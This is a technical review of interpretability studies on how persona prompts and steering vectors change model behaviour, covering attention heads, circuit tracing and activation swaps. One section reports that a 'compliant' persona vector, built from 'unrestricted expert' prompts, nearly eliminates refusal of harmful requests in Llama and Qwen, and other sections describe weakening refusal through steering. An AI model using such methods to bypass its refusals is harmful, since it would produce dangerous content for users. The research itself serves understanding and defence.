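Persona prompts change the style and attitude of a whole response. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) traced this effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser". At each layer, they took the difference between the mean residual-stream activations under persona prompts and under neutral system prompts. The direction of this difference changed gradually in early layers, shifted sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed nearly constant.

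To find the heads responsible, they compared each head's contribution with that of the whole attention layer. If c_i is the difference that a persona prompt makes to the output of head i, the head's score is

s_i = c_i · (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_H)

where H is the number of heads in the layer. A head scores highly if it contributes a lot in the direction that the layer as a whole contributes. The same three heads stood out for all six personas in each model, and Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads.

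They tested these heads with both prompting and steering. In Qwen, they gave the model persona prompts and set the output of high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then also in layers 15 and 19. This sharply weakened the persona, while zeroing random heads did not. Coherence and general knowledge remained stable, and performance on IFEval, a test of instruction following, held until they zeroed heads in layer 19. A persona prompt can therefore depend on heads that are unnecessary for following other instructions, which is further evidence that prompting has more than one mechanism. Zeroing more heads in layers 24 and 18 made little further difference, perhaps because little of the persona was left.

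In the steering test, adding the persona vector to the output of individual high-scoring heads during neutral prompts made the persona appear. Subtracting the vector from these heads during persona prompts suppressed it. The similarity between steering and prompting is partly built in, because the vector is the change that persona prompts make to those outputs. But the test does show that changing a few heads is enough to affect the style of a whole response.

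For ordinary persona steering, Izawa and colleagues also added vectors to the residual stream at the layers that earlier work had recommended, usually after layer 20 in Qwen and after layer 16 in Llama. These vectors enter after the style modulation heads, which are in layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. The heads read only the input to their own layer, so they cannot respond to the vector at any position, except through the words it makes the model write. This fits late joining, in which the vector replaces the output of the heads and the remaining layers may process it as they would process a persona prompt. Zeroing the heads during ordinary steering would test whether the vector replaces their output. If it does, the persona should survive, even though persona prompts need the same heads.

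Steering through the heads also kept the text more coherent. For humour in Qwen, steering the selected heads could reach an average trait score of 60.7 with coherence at 80 or more, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the MLP. Across six personas, each added and subtracted, the heads gave the best results in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. One explanation is that a residual-stream vector includes other differences between the two sets of prompts, which later layers then amplify. The clear localisation may not extend to larger models, since several attention layers contained such heads in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B.

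### Whether persona comes before refusal

A persona can also determine whether a model refuses. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied this with a "compliant" persona vector in the same two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They extracted it from system prompts such as one describing "an unrestricted expert", contrasted with prompts that called for evasion. They added it at layer 20 while the model answered 313 harmful requests. In some runs they also added a refusal direction, and in others they removed the persona direction v̂, a vector of length 1, with

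h ← h − (h · v̂)v̂

The table gives the share of requests that the models refused:

| Intervention | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona vector at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| The same, with refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| The same, with refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| The same, with persona removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| The same, with persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
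| The same, with persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| The same, with persona removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| The same, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Fewer refusals did not always mean more compliance. With the persona vector, 42.2% of Llama's responses counted as harmful. Another 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, and were typically incoherent or off topic. On 50 harmless prompts, every response remained coherent with the vector applied.

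Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal but that the persona prevents it from being expressed in late layers. Their most prominent result, that refusal recovers when the persona direction is removed at layer 20, adds little support because the removal only undoes the addition of the persona vector at that layer. Removal at layer 18 could not have worked because the vector had not yet been added. The result at layer 22 is more informative because most of the vector's effect still depended on the same direction two layers after it was added. At layer 24, removing that direction restored much less refusal, probably because the intervening layers had already passed the effect on to other directions.

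The persona vector only partly opposes the refusal direction. Their cosine similarity at layer 20 was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. The vector is also not fully independent of refusal, since some of the contrasting system prompts explicitly told the model to refuse.

Adding refusal early is also hard to compare with adding it late. With refusal added at layer 14, a safety classifier flagged 98.1% of Llama's responses as unsafe, but a separate judge found almost no usable harmful information in them. This suggests that the combination disrupted the model in some other way, which Zhong and Li acknowledge is possible.

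Zhong and Li chose to add their persona vector at layer 20, so it could affect only what happened from that layer on. A persona prompt influences the model from the first layer. In Llama, the persona directions that Izawa and colleagues traced had settled by layer 14. A prompt might therefore weaken refusal at an earlier layer, for instance by changing how the model represents the harmful request.

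Zhong and Li used persona prompts only to extract the vector and did not test how the prompts themselves affected refusal. Removing the persona direction at layer 22 while the model runs with a persona prompt would test whether the prompt and the vector work the same way. If refusal returned, both would depend on that direction in late layers. If it did not, the prompt would suppress refusal through another mechanism or before layer 22.

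## Circuits traced in steered runs

Disabling a head can show that a behaviour depends on it, but not how a steering vector's effect travels from the layer where it is added to the model's output. Cheng and colleagues traced that path for refusal in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added their vector at every token of the prompt and the response, which made the models refuse harmless requests when applied in one direction and weakened refusal in the other.

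### Tracing a vector through a whole response

Circuit searches usually compare two prompts that differ by a word or two, such as the Louvre and Colosseum prompts. A steered run and its baseline contain the same text, so Cheng and colleagues compared the steered activations with the unsteered ones instead. Patching each connection in turn would take too long, since Qwen has 195,865 of them above the steering layer. The researchers estimated the results with edge attribution patching, which gives a connection (an edge) from component u to component v the score

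score(u → v) = (u_steered − u_base) · (1/T) Σ ∂m/∂v

The first factor is the change that steering makes to the output of u. The gradient ∂m/∂v measures how a small change in the input of v affects m, the score difference between the steered and unsteered next tokens. The sum covers T = 10 runs, with the vector at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% of its full strength.

The runs at partial strength account for the model's nonlinear response to steering. Suppose steering increases a component's output by 2 units, and the gradient falls evenly from 0.5 without steering to 0.1 at full strength. The average gradient is 0.3, so the edge scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Using only the gradient at full strength would give a score of 0.2 and make the edge look unimportant.

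Cheng and colleagues averaged the scores over the positions in teacher-forced responses where the two runs would produce different next tokens. In Gemma, these were only about a quarter of the positions.

They then kept the highest-scoring edges until the circuit recovered 85% of the steering effect:

| Model | Steering layer | Edges from that layer on | Edges in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
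| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20 | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The edges outside the circuit recovered almost nothing on their own, so the vector works through a limited part of the network. That part still contains 13,500 edges, far too many to inspect by hand.

### Three vectors and one circuit

Cheng and colleagues obtained refusal vectors for Gemma and Llama in three ways. Besides the difference-in-means vector, they trained one vector to make the model predict responses that showed the desired behaviour, and another on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The cosine similarities between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. Two random directions in Llama's 3,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the vectors were related, but not closely.

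The vectors' circuits were much more alike. A larger circuit for one vector contained about 90% of the edges in a smaller circuit for another. The largest circuits in this comparison held about 14% of all edges, so chance would give an overlap of at most about 14%. The circuits were also largely interchangeable. When one vector steered the model and only another vector's circuit could transmit the effect, most of the effect remained. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of it.

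Venkatesh and Kurapath argued from the mathematics of equivalent vectors that dissimilar directions can have the same effect. The measurements here show a case of this, in which the directions also act through the same circuits.

The three vectors were not fully independent, because some of the text used to train the second and third came from a model steered with the first. Cheng and colleagues also applied all three at the same layer and did not test other layers. The scoring may also explain part of the overlap, since the gradient depends mostly on which components can influence refusal and less on the vector. The interchange test is stronger evidence because it measures the effect directly.

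Cheng and colleagues also set the vectors' dimensions to zero, starting with those that contributed least per unit of length. Most of the effect survived until about 85% were gone in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama, and the remaining dimensions overlapped across the three vectors more than chance would predict. In Llama, though, a difference-in-means vector with 99.7% of its dimensions removed could hardly induce refusal but kept most of its ability to weaken it. Inducing and weakening refusal may thus depend on partly different dimensions, and a circuit averaged over both could hide this difference.

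### Why the values matter more than the attention scores

An edge into an attention head can end at its queries or keys, which belong to the QK circuit, or at its values, which belong to the OV circuit. The strongest edges in the steering circuits mostly avoided queries and keys:

| Where the edge ends | Gemma, top 100 | Llama, top 1,000 | Qwen, top 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
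| Keys | 0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Values | 16.0% | 31.9% | 24.0% |
| MLPs | 50.0% | 52.8% | 56.0% |
| Output decoder | 34.0% | 7.8% | 14.2% |

In the complete circuits, queries received 35% of the edges in Llama and 37% in Qwen. But most of these edges were weak, and queries receive more than half of all available edges in both models.

Some simple algebra explains why values matter so much. Let x_j be the state at position j, a_j the attention that a head gives to it, and W the head's OV matrix. Without steering, the head's output is Σ a_j W x_j. Adding αs at every position gives

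Σ a_j W(x_j + αs) = Σ a_j W x_j + αWs

because the attention weights add up to 1. The head passes on αWs whichever tokens it attends to. Cheng and colleagues call this vector Ws the steering value vector. It depends only on the steering vector and the model's weights, so one can compute it without any input.

Real models add one complication. Before a head reads a state, the model divides it by its root-mean-square size r_j and multiplies each dimension by a learned number, together written γ. The extra term becomes

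α (Σ a_j / r_j) W(γ ⊙ s)

where ⊙ means multiplication dimension by dimension. The direction is still the same for every input, but the length varies. If two tokens have sizes 10 and 20, attention weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give a factor of 0.06, while weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.085.

Similar algebra suggests why keys matter so little. Adding the same vector at every position changes each key by the same amount, which shifts all of a head's attention scores equally. The softmax function, which turns the scores into weights, cancels any change that all the scores share. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) gives the general condition that steering changes attention only if the shift in scores differs between positions. Normalisation and position encoding make the cancellation incomplete. A change in the query does not cancel, because its product with each key is different.

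Cheng and colleagues tested the importance of attention scores directly. For each new token, they ran the model without steering and saved its attention weights, then ran it with steering but with the saved weights in every layer. They also removed the steering value vectors, held all values at their unsteered levels, and subtracted the vector from the input of every MLP. The first three columns give the share of harmless requests that the steered model still refused. The last gives the average loss over all three models and both directions of steering:

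| Change to the steered run | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 98% | – |
| Unsteered attention weights | 97% | 86% | 93% | 8.83% |
| No steering value vectors | 65% | 11% | 81% | 47.00% |
| Unsteered values | 43% | 1% | 51% | 64.00% |
| Vector subtracted from MLP inputs | 71% | 47% | 38% | 45.17% |

Changes in the heads' attention patterns therefore contribute little to refusal steering, although the loss reached 15% for one direction in Llama. The steering value vectors account for about three quarters of the loss from fixing all the values. Most of the heads' contribution thus comes from applying their own weights directly to s, without earlier components processing it first.

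The test is most reliable at the start of a response. Later, the unsteered pass processes text the steered model has written, so its attention weights may be those of a model in the middle of refusing. This probably doesn't overturn the result, because refusals usually begin with the first few words, but the test provides weaker evidence about what sustains the steered behavior over a long response.

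The result may also depend on steering strength. Cheng and colleagues steered at α = 1. *Don't Lose Focus* reports that steering through queries can move attention away from tokens that a task needs, and does so more often at higher strengths. Its main measure is the loss of performance on general knowledge and mathematics questions. A change in attention could lower that performance while barely affecting the refusal rate.

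It also matters that the vector is added to every token. In Zhu and Zhu's construction, only one token receives the vector, so that token's key changes relative to the others and the change does not cancel. Steering a single token can therefore depend on the QK circuit even if ordinary refusal steering does not.

### Reading the steering value vectors

One can decode a steering value vector into words the same way as a residual-stream state. In Gemma, the vector trained to predict refusals decodes to apparent noise, including web-address fragments and the Italian word "disambiguazione". After passing through one head in layer 16, it decodes to "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". The same head produces similar words for all three vectors.

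Other heads are less consistent across the vectors. A head in layer 25 yields words related to harm for two of the vectors, but none are among the top 100 for the third. One head in layer 17 acts opposite to the rest, since its value vector decodes to harmful words only after its sign is reversed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that when a direction works for some heads, it forces others to represent the opposite.

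The displayed words were selected from each head's top twenty, and decoding to "forbidding" does not prove that the model uses the vector in that sense. Still, the words suggest what the shared circuit does. Vectors that look unrelated when they enter the model become more alike after the heads transform them.

### Task vectors trained from scratch

In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied seven tasks other than refusal, including capitals, antonyms and sentiment. They trained a vector by gradient descent to make the correct answers more likely, rather than extracting it from prompted runs, and added it only at the last token of a query without examples. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy. Vectors taken from prompted runs reached about 37%, and prompts with eight examples reached slightly under 80%.

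When the trained vector θ is added only at the last token, it contributes a_N Wθ to a head's output, where a_N is the head's attention to that token. The head's attention pattern therefore controls how much the vector contributes, even if the vector does not change that pattern.

To test the role of the OV circuits, the researchers summed Wθ over all later heads, rescaled the sum to the original vector's length and injected it in place of the original. They also added θ itself to the final layer. This restored much of the gain in accuracy, while a similar reconstruction from MLPs restored much less. These results need not conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that about half of the strongest edges ended at MLPs, because the rebuilt vector enters at the original layer and the later MLPs still process it. The experiment shows that the heads transform the vector into a useful direction,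 but not whether they could improve accuracy without the MLPs.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the heads that mattered most after injection. They scored each head by multiplying the size of its output by the sensitivity of the correct answer's probability to that output, and called the top 10% "key heads". Zeroing these heads reduced accuracy far more than zeroing random ones. The key heads clustered just after the injection layer and again in the final layers. They also attended more to the last few tokens than random heads did, as expected from the factor a_N.

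The early cluster probably reflects where the experimenters put the vector. In a prompted run, reading heads deliver the task information in several layers, so the few layers just after layer 16 should not matter more than others. The cluster in the final layers is more likely to be machinery that prompts also use. But the search could also have picked up heads that simply process the query, which any run would need.

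The vector's effect changed almost linearly between the two clusters. For a sentiment task, the researchers fitted a single matrix to the effect of all the layers between injection and output. They used it to build a new vector meant to raise the scores of both labels, which worked about as well as the trained vector at most layers. Splitting the matrix into a rotation and a stretch showed that the model rotated vectors from early layers towards the label words, while vectors from late layers already pointed that way and mainly changed in length.

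Yang and colleagues did compare these runs with prompted ones, but only on three measures taken at each layer: how often the state decoded to the right label, how far the right label scored above the wrong one, and how closely the state aligned with the label words. Injecting vectors at layer 8 moved all three gradually towards their values for prompts with examples, while injecting them at layer 24 did so at once. This agreement near the output does not show that the same heads produced it.

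### Reasoning vectors in the last two layers

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one vector per layer and analysed the last two layers in detail, where little computation is left to trace.

The last-layer vector in Qwen raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half of the gain from retraining the whole model. No layer comes after it, so it can only change the scores of output tokens. Its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the response. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave the unsteered model about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the vector favoured "Step" and helped less. Adding "Step" to the prompt also improved the unsteered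 model, and with greedy decoding it worked better than the vector.

Here steering and prompting largely converge, but they do so in the text, as with the word "Sorry" in Zhu and Zhu's refusal experiment.

After the penultimate layer, one block of attention heads and an MLP remains. In Qwen, adding the vector after the attention heads kept over half of the gain, so much of the effect needed only the MLP and the decoder. Feeding the vector to the values of one head closed the remaining gap, but feeding it to the queries or keys of any single head did little. In Llama, adding the vector after the attention heads kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. In both models, a vector trained to be added after the heads did as well as the original.

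This fits the small role of the QK circuit in refusal steering. Sinii and colleagues derive the constant value term in the same way, but ignore normalisation. However, a vector added one block before the end can influence only a few heads. The detailed tracing does not cover the best single-layer vectors in Qwen, which were added in the middle layers and reached about 40%.

Sinii and colleagues made a broader comparison that included all layers. They tracked the change each vector caused as that change moved through the model, and compared it with the vectors they had trained for later layers. The two soon became nearly perpendicular. At the final layer of Qwen, however, the average changes caused by vectors from all but the last layer had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. This agreement is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since all the vectors were trained on the same reward.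 Sinii and colleagues conclude that vectors at different layers rely on different learned mechanisms. If so, the circuit that Cheng and colleagues describe may be shared only by vectors added at the same layer. That would complicate any comparison with a prompt, which acts in every layer.

### Whether a word retraces its own circuit

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) argue more directly for convergence in *Circuit Fingerprints*. They propose that a model uses the same structure to read a word as to produce it. The components that process "Paris" in a prompt would also produce "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France. If this is right, a prompt that mentions a concept and a vector that pushes the output towards it could both work through the same components.

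To test the idea, they ran the model on "Paris" alone and on "Rome" alone, and took the difference Δr between the two final-layer states. They then ran it on the questions about France and Italy, and recorded the difference Δo in each component's output. The component's score is

S = Δo · (WᵀΔr / ‖Δr‖)

where W is the matrix that writes the component's output into the residual stream. The score is high if changing the question from Italy to France moves that output from "Rome" towards "Paris".

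Circuits built from such scores did nearly as well as circuits from gradient methods in four models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. One task was to complete "Bob gave a bottle to" with the right name from earlier in the text. On this task in GPT-2 Small, the new method scored 0.98 for preserved performance, and two gradient methods scored 0.97. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.2 1B, the new method and the simpler gradient method both scored 0.87, and the other gradient method scored 0.95.

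These results support a shared direction more than shared components. The decoder must read "Paris" from some direction in the final state, so any component that promotes "Paris" must write along that direction. The information about which components respond comes from the two questions, through Δo. The researchers also considered only the final token position and left out normalisation, so the method captures little of how information travels between tokens.

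Saurez and colleagues' steering experiment comes closer to a comparison with prompts. They took directions from instructions such as "Answer with joy" and applied them at 25 attention heads in Llama 3.2 1B. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.8% of the steered responses, compared with 53.1% of the responses to instructions. Steering did much better than instructions for joy (87.8% against 49.0%) but much worse for anger (24.5% against 55.1%). If the directions only reactivated what the instructions had activated, one would expect the two methods to succeed on roughly the same emotions. However, differences in strength between the methods could also explain the pattern, and the researchers did not trace a circuit in the steered runs.

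### The missing prompted circuit

None of these studies traced both a prompted run and a steered run for the same behaviour in the same model. Cheng and colleagues came close, because they generated refusals by putting an instruction to refuse before harmless questions. But they used only the text of those refusals, to train two of their vectors, and every circuit they report comes from comparing a steered run with an unsteered one.

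In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) used contrasting prompts to choose which attention heads to steer. They ran a model on a request for prose, replaced one head's output with its output from a matching request for verse, and measured how much more likely a verse response became relative to a prose one. They did the same for refusal, contrasting harmful with harmless requests, and for sycophancy. Then they steered the model at the heads with the largest effects.

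Across three models of 10.7 to 14 billion parameters, steering at these heads succeeded 40% of the time on average, compared with 34% for heads chosen with linear classifiers and 27% for random heads. This suggests that heads that carry a difference between prompts are somewhat better places to steer. It is modest evidence for overlap, because the experiment added vectors directly to those heads, and an ordinary vector in the residual stream might work through different ones. On some tasks and models, steering every head at once worked as well as steering the selected heads. The refusal results also can't supply the missing half of Cheng and colleagues' comparison, since the models differ and the prompts contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, without an instruction to refuse.

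Tracing the prompted run would require adding a neutral instruction to the baseline, equal in length to the real one, so that token positions align. One could then steer the model while letting only the prompt's circuit carry the effect, as Cheng and colleagues did with pairs of vectors. If the prompt's circuit above the steering layer recovered most of the effect, that would suggest that prompting and steering merge early. If the effect recovered only when the late part of the vector's circuit was replaced by the late part of the prompt's, that would suggest that they merge late. If recovery was no better than with random circuits, that would suggest that they use separate routes.

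The small role of attention scores in steering does not decide between these possibilities. A prompt works only through attention, so it would fail in a run given the attention weights of an unprompted run, whichever possibility is true. A fairer test would block attention to the instruction only above the layer where the steering vector is added. If the prompt still worked, the information needed from the instruction would already have reached later tokens by that layer, and the prompted run might need as little further change in attention as the steered run.

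## Swapping activations between prompted and steered runs

Tracing a circuit shows how a steering vector affects the output, but not whether a prompt does so in the same way. A more direct test is to copy activations from a prompted run into a steered run, or the reverse, and check whether the answer stays the same. None of the experiments below does exactly this. The closest is in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, where Shih, Winnicki and Darve start from one baseline and either copy in activations from a good prompt or add a steering vector.

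### What each swap can show

Suppose a vector for capitals enters a 32-layer model after layer 10, only at the last token, where the answer will appear. Let m be the model's raw score for "Warsaw" minus its score for a wrong answer. The share of the effect present after a swap is

E = (m(patched) − m(baseline)) / (m(full) − m(baseline))

where "full" means the unpatched prompted or steered run. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer score differences to probabilities because components contribute to them almost linearly. They warn that a score difference can also rise when a patch merely damages the model, if the baseline favours the wrong answer.

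Copying the prompted state into the baseline run tests whether the prompt's information has reached the last token by a given layer. Copying the baseline state into the prompted run tests whether the answer still depends on the prompted state at that layer. In early layers it often doesn't, because later layers read the prompt again. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports an example from a task with swapped names in the input. Restoring the original states of certain marker tokens before layer 13 had no effect, because those tokens read the wrong names again in layers 13 to 16.

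If the experimenter adds the vector only at the last token, copying that token's steered state into the baseline run recreates the steered run. Copying the prompted state into the steered run erases the vector's entire effect, so the result is the same as copying that state into the baseline run. Adding the vector at every token makes both swaps informative, because the other tokens then keep their altered states.

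Copying the steered state into the prompted run needs a control, since the answer may survive only because later layers read the instruction again. Survival is therefore informative only at layers where copying in the baseline state would destroy the answer. Even at those layers, swapping the whole state can't show whether the two routes join late or stay separate. The state contains everything the rest of the steered computation needs from that token, so a separate route would continue inside the prompted run. The prediction that swaps fail until close to the output if the routes are separate therefore applies to swaps of component outputs rather than whole states.

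The following figures are illustrative and assume that MLPs in layers 19 to 24 look up the capital in every prompted run. Under early merging, the instruction has reached the last token by layer 10. Under the other two hypotheses, attention heads move it there in layers 11 to 18.

| Swap at the last token | Early merging | Late joining | Separate route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted state after layer 10 into baseline | 95% | 10% | 10% |
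| Steered state after layer 20 into prompted | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Steered attention outputs, layers 11–18, into prompted | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Baseline MLP outputs, layers 19–24, into prompted | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Steered MLP outputs, layers 19–24, into prompted | 95% | 95% | 15% |
| Prompted MLP outputs, layers 19–24, into baseline | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Steered MLP outputs, layers 19–24, into baseline | 80% | 80% | 5% |
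| Prompted MLP outputs, layers 19–24, into steered | 95% | 95% | 175% |

Swapping attention outputs distinguishes early merging from late joining, because a steered run has no instruction for the reading heads to read. Swapping MLP outputs reveals a separate route. If steering takes such a route, the steered run's MLPs don't perform the lookup, so their outputs have no use in the prompted run. Swapping in the other direction adds the prompt's lookup to an effect that the steered run already produces by other means, which brings the combined effect to 175%.

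An instruction placed before the query can change the state of "Poland" as well as that of the last token, and later layers may attend to "Poland" again. Swapping only the last token's state leaves the difference at "Poland" in place, so one would also need to swap the states of the query tokens, both alone and together with that of the last token.

Whole-state swaps show the layer by which information has arrived, but not which attention heads moved it there. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studied a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could rely on either the context or prior knowledge. Whole-state swaps suggested that the choice between them was in place after layer 16, but other experiments were needed to trace it to attention in layers 13 to 16. Copying only the attention output is more targeted, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does this alongside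 whole-state swaps from a baseline run into a run with a negative instruction.

Swapping a single head may be too small a change to have much effect. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) restores the surrounding residual stream together with each head, because one head's output has almost no effect when the rest of the stream is corrupted. A failed single-head swap between prompted and steered runs is therefore weak evidence that prompting and steering take separate routes. Swapping groups of components, as in the table, is a better test.

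Using different queries in the two runs helps show what a state contains. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) copied a state from one run into another with a different question and context. When the swap was at about 40% to 80% of the model's depth, models applied the other run's question to their own context. When it was at later layers, they gave the other run's answer. In a test on capitals, one could copy states from a prompted run on France, and then from a steered run on France, into a baseline run on Poland. An output of "Warsaw" would mean that the state carries the operation, and "Paris" would mean that it carries a finished answer. If prompting and steering converge, the output should change from "Warsaw" to "Paris" at about the same layer for both kinds of state.

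### Why a complete swap proves nothing

After any layer, the remaining layers work only from the residual stream at all positions. Copying all of it therefore reproduces the source run's output, whatever mechanism produced it. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) confirms this with two small models. Replacing the states for "What language is spoken in France?" with those for "What is the capital of Australia?" gave exactly the source run's output probabilities at every one of the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M and the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

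Some smaller swaps are also uninformative. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) considers two prompts of equal length that differ only at certain tokens, and copies the keys and values of those tokens from one run to the other in every layer. All other tokens start with the same embeddings in both runs. If their activations match going into a layer, they attend to the same keys and receive the same values, so their activations also match coming out. By induction, they match at the output too. This holds even for a randomly initialised transformer, so perfect recovery only confirms that the code works. An informative swap has to leave something out, for example by covering only some layers or by copying values without keys.

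A prompted run is usually longer than a steered one, so the experimenter also has to decide which positions correspond. One solution is to match tokens instead of position numbers. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) does this by finding the index of the same token in a prompt with and without extra text before it. The matched tokens are still at different distances from the start, which can change their activations slightly. Adding a neutral instruction of equal length to the steered run avoids this, as in circuit tracing. Exact alignment isn't always possible. In *Deneb-Vritra*, 86% of the spans containing names had the same number of tokens after the swap.

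Alignment also lets researchers measure the layer at which a prompted run stops using its instruction tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte distinguish the effect that a prompt has accumulated up to a layer from the effect that the layer itself adds. To isolate the added effect, they feed the prompted activations into the layer but replace those at the instruction tokens with activations from an unsteered pass. If the added effect were close to zero in every layer above some point, the prompted run would have stopped using the instruction tokens there.

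### An edit that the model continues from

Shih and colleagues first built a test case where they knew what a genuine change of internal state should do. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and write down the state after each move. In one version of the task, D8, the states behave like the eight ways of turning and flipping a square card, while another version, Q8, follows a different rule. In both, one part of the state does not depend on the order of the moves, but a hidden bit does, so the model has to keep track of that bit.

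They then changed the hidden bit inside the model without changing the text. At layer 12, at the token where the model had just written the bit, they set

z̃ = z + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here z is the residual stream, μ(s) is its average over examples in state s, and s̃ is the same state with the hidden bit flipped. Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace called a register. Suppose, by analogy, that a model has written a running total of 7 and an experimenter changes its internal value to 5. If the next instruction is to add 2, a model that uses the edited value will write 7 instead of 9.

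Similarly, when the original and edited states led to different next bits, the fine-tuned model followed the edited state 80% of the time in Q8 and 91% in D8. With edits of the same dimension in random directions, it did so about 2% of the time. In Mistral-7B, the figures for the register edit were 93% and 94%.

Two controls show that the edit supplied a state, not just an answer. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the upcoming move, the next state changed accordingly. They also copied in an activation from a real example whose own next bit conflicted with the correct result of the current move. The model followed the current move 80% of the time in Q8 and 90% in D8, and otherwise repeated the example's continuation. The effect could also last through a sequence the model wrote itself. In D8, the final answer agreed with the edited state in 85% of the sequences that were correct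 up to the edit, which made up 77% of the total.

Steering the Q8 model with function vectors produced similar behaviour through a different local change. On new examples, the vectors produced the intended next bit 64% of the time. But the change they made to the residual stream was 2.19 times as long as the register edit, and only 5.7% to 13.4% of its squared length lay in the register's subspace. That is still far more than the roughly 0.4% expected for a random direction. Later layers might also convert the rest into a register value, as Shih and colleagues acknowledge.

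### Copying a good prompt's state at an early layer

In their main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B puts verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translates English into Spanish. Each baseline prompt contains ten examples with shuffled answers, and a matching good prompt has the same examples with the correct answers. The researchers built a function vector for each task and used separate data to choose a layer and strength at which it worked well. They chose block 7 of 28 at strength 15 in Qwen, and block 8 of 32 at strength 10 in Llama.

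They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of an alternative on 64 new prompts. As a reference, they replaced the last token's state with its state in the good prompt's run, at the chosen block and again after every later block. This multiplied the odds of the correct answer over the alternative by about 80 in Qwen and 14 in Llama. Much of that success is automatic. The replacement includes the final block, so the first token of the answer has exactly the probability that it would have after the good prompt. The other results are therefore roughly shares of the good prompt's advantage over the shuffled one:

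| Intervention at the chosen block | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| State from the good prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, lengthened to match the vector | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change from other prompts, same length | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
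| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The "natural change" is the difference between the last token's states after the good and shuffled prompts. Copying the good prompt's state at one block gave less than 2% of the reference gain. The function vector gave 54% and 82%, but it was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. When shortened to the natural length, it had almost no effect. So at these layers, successful steering doesn't recreate the state that a good prompt produces, which is strong evidence against early merging in these two settings.

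The result is compatible with late joining, and the choice of layer may explain much of it. The heads that supplied the function vectors are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama. The state copied from the good prompt's run was taken after block 7 or 8, before these heads act, so it cannot contain their output. After the patch, the heads read the shuffled examples still in the context, whereas the steering vector supplies their average output in advance. A patch after layer 18 in Qwen or layer 13 in Llama would better test whether the good prompt's state is sufficient.

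Other experiments show that a natural activation at one position can be enough. Hendel and colleagues' task vector, an activation saved at a middle layer, usually overrode even examples of a conflicting task. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) gives another example in Llama-3.1-8B, the model Shih and colleagues used for translation. Each prompt lists 1,400 tokens of a random walk among 16 words, arranged as either a grid or a ring, and the model predicts the next word. The researchers copied the last token's state from a walk on one arrangement into a walk on the other that ended in the same word. Copying the state after layer 16 recovered 60% of the difference in the model's preferences, compared with 86% after layer 26 and 99% after layer 30.

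The walk on the other arrangement remained in the context, so the model could have read it again, but this did not cancel the patch's effect. The result for layer 16 of 32 is more informative about mechanism than the one for layer 30, because a state that late may already contain the finished prediction. The task differs from translation, but the comparison makes it unlikely that one-position patches fail in general.

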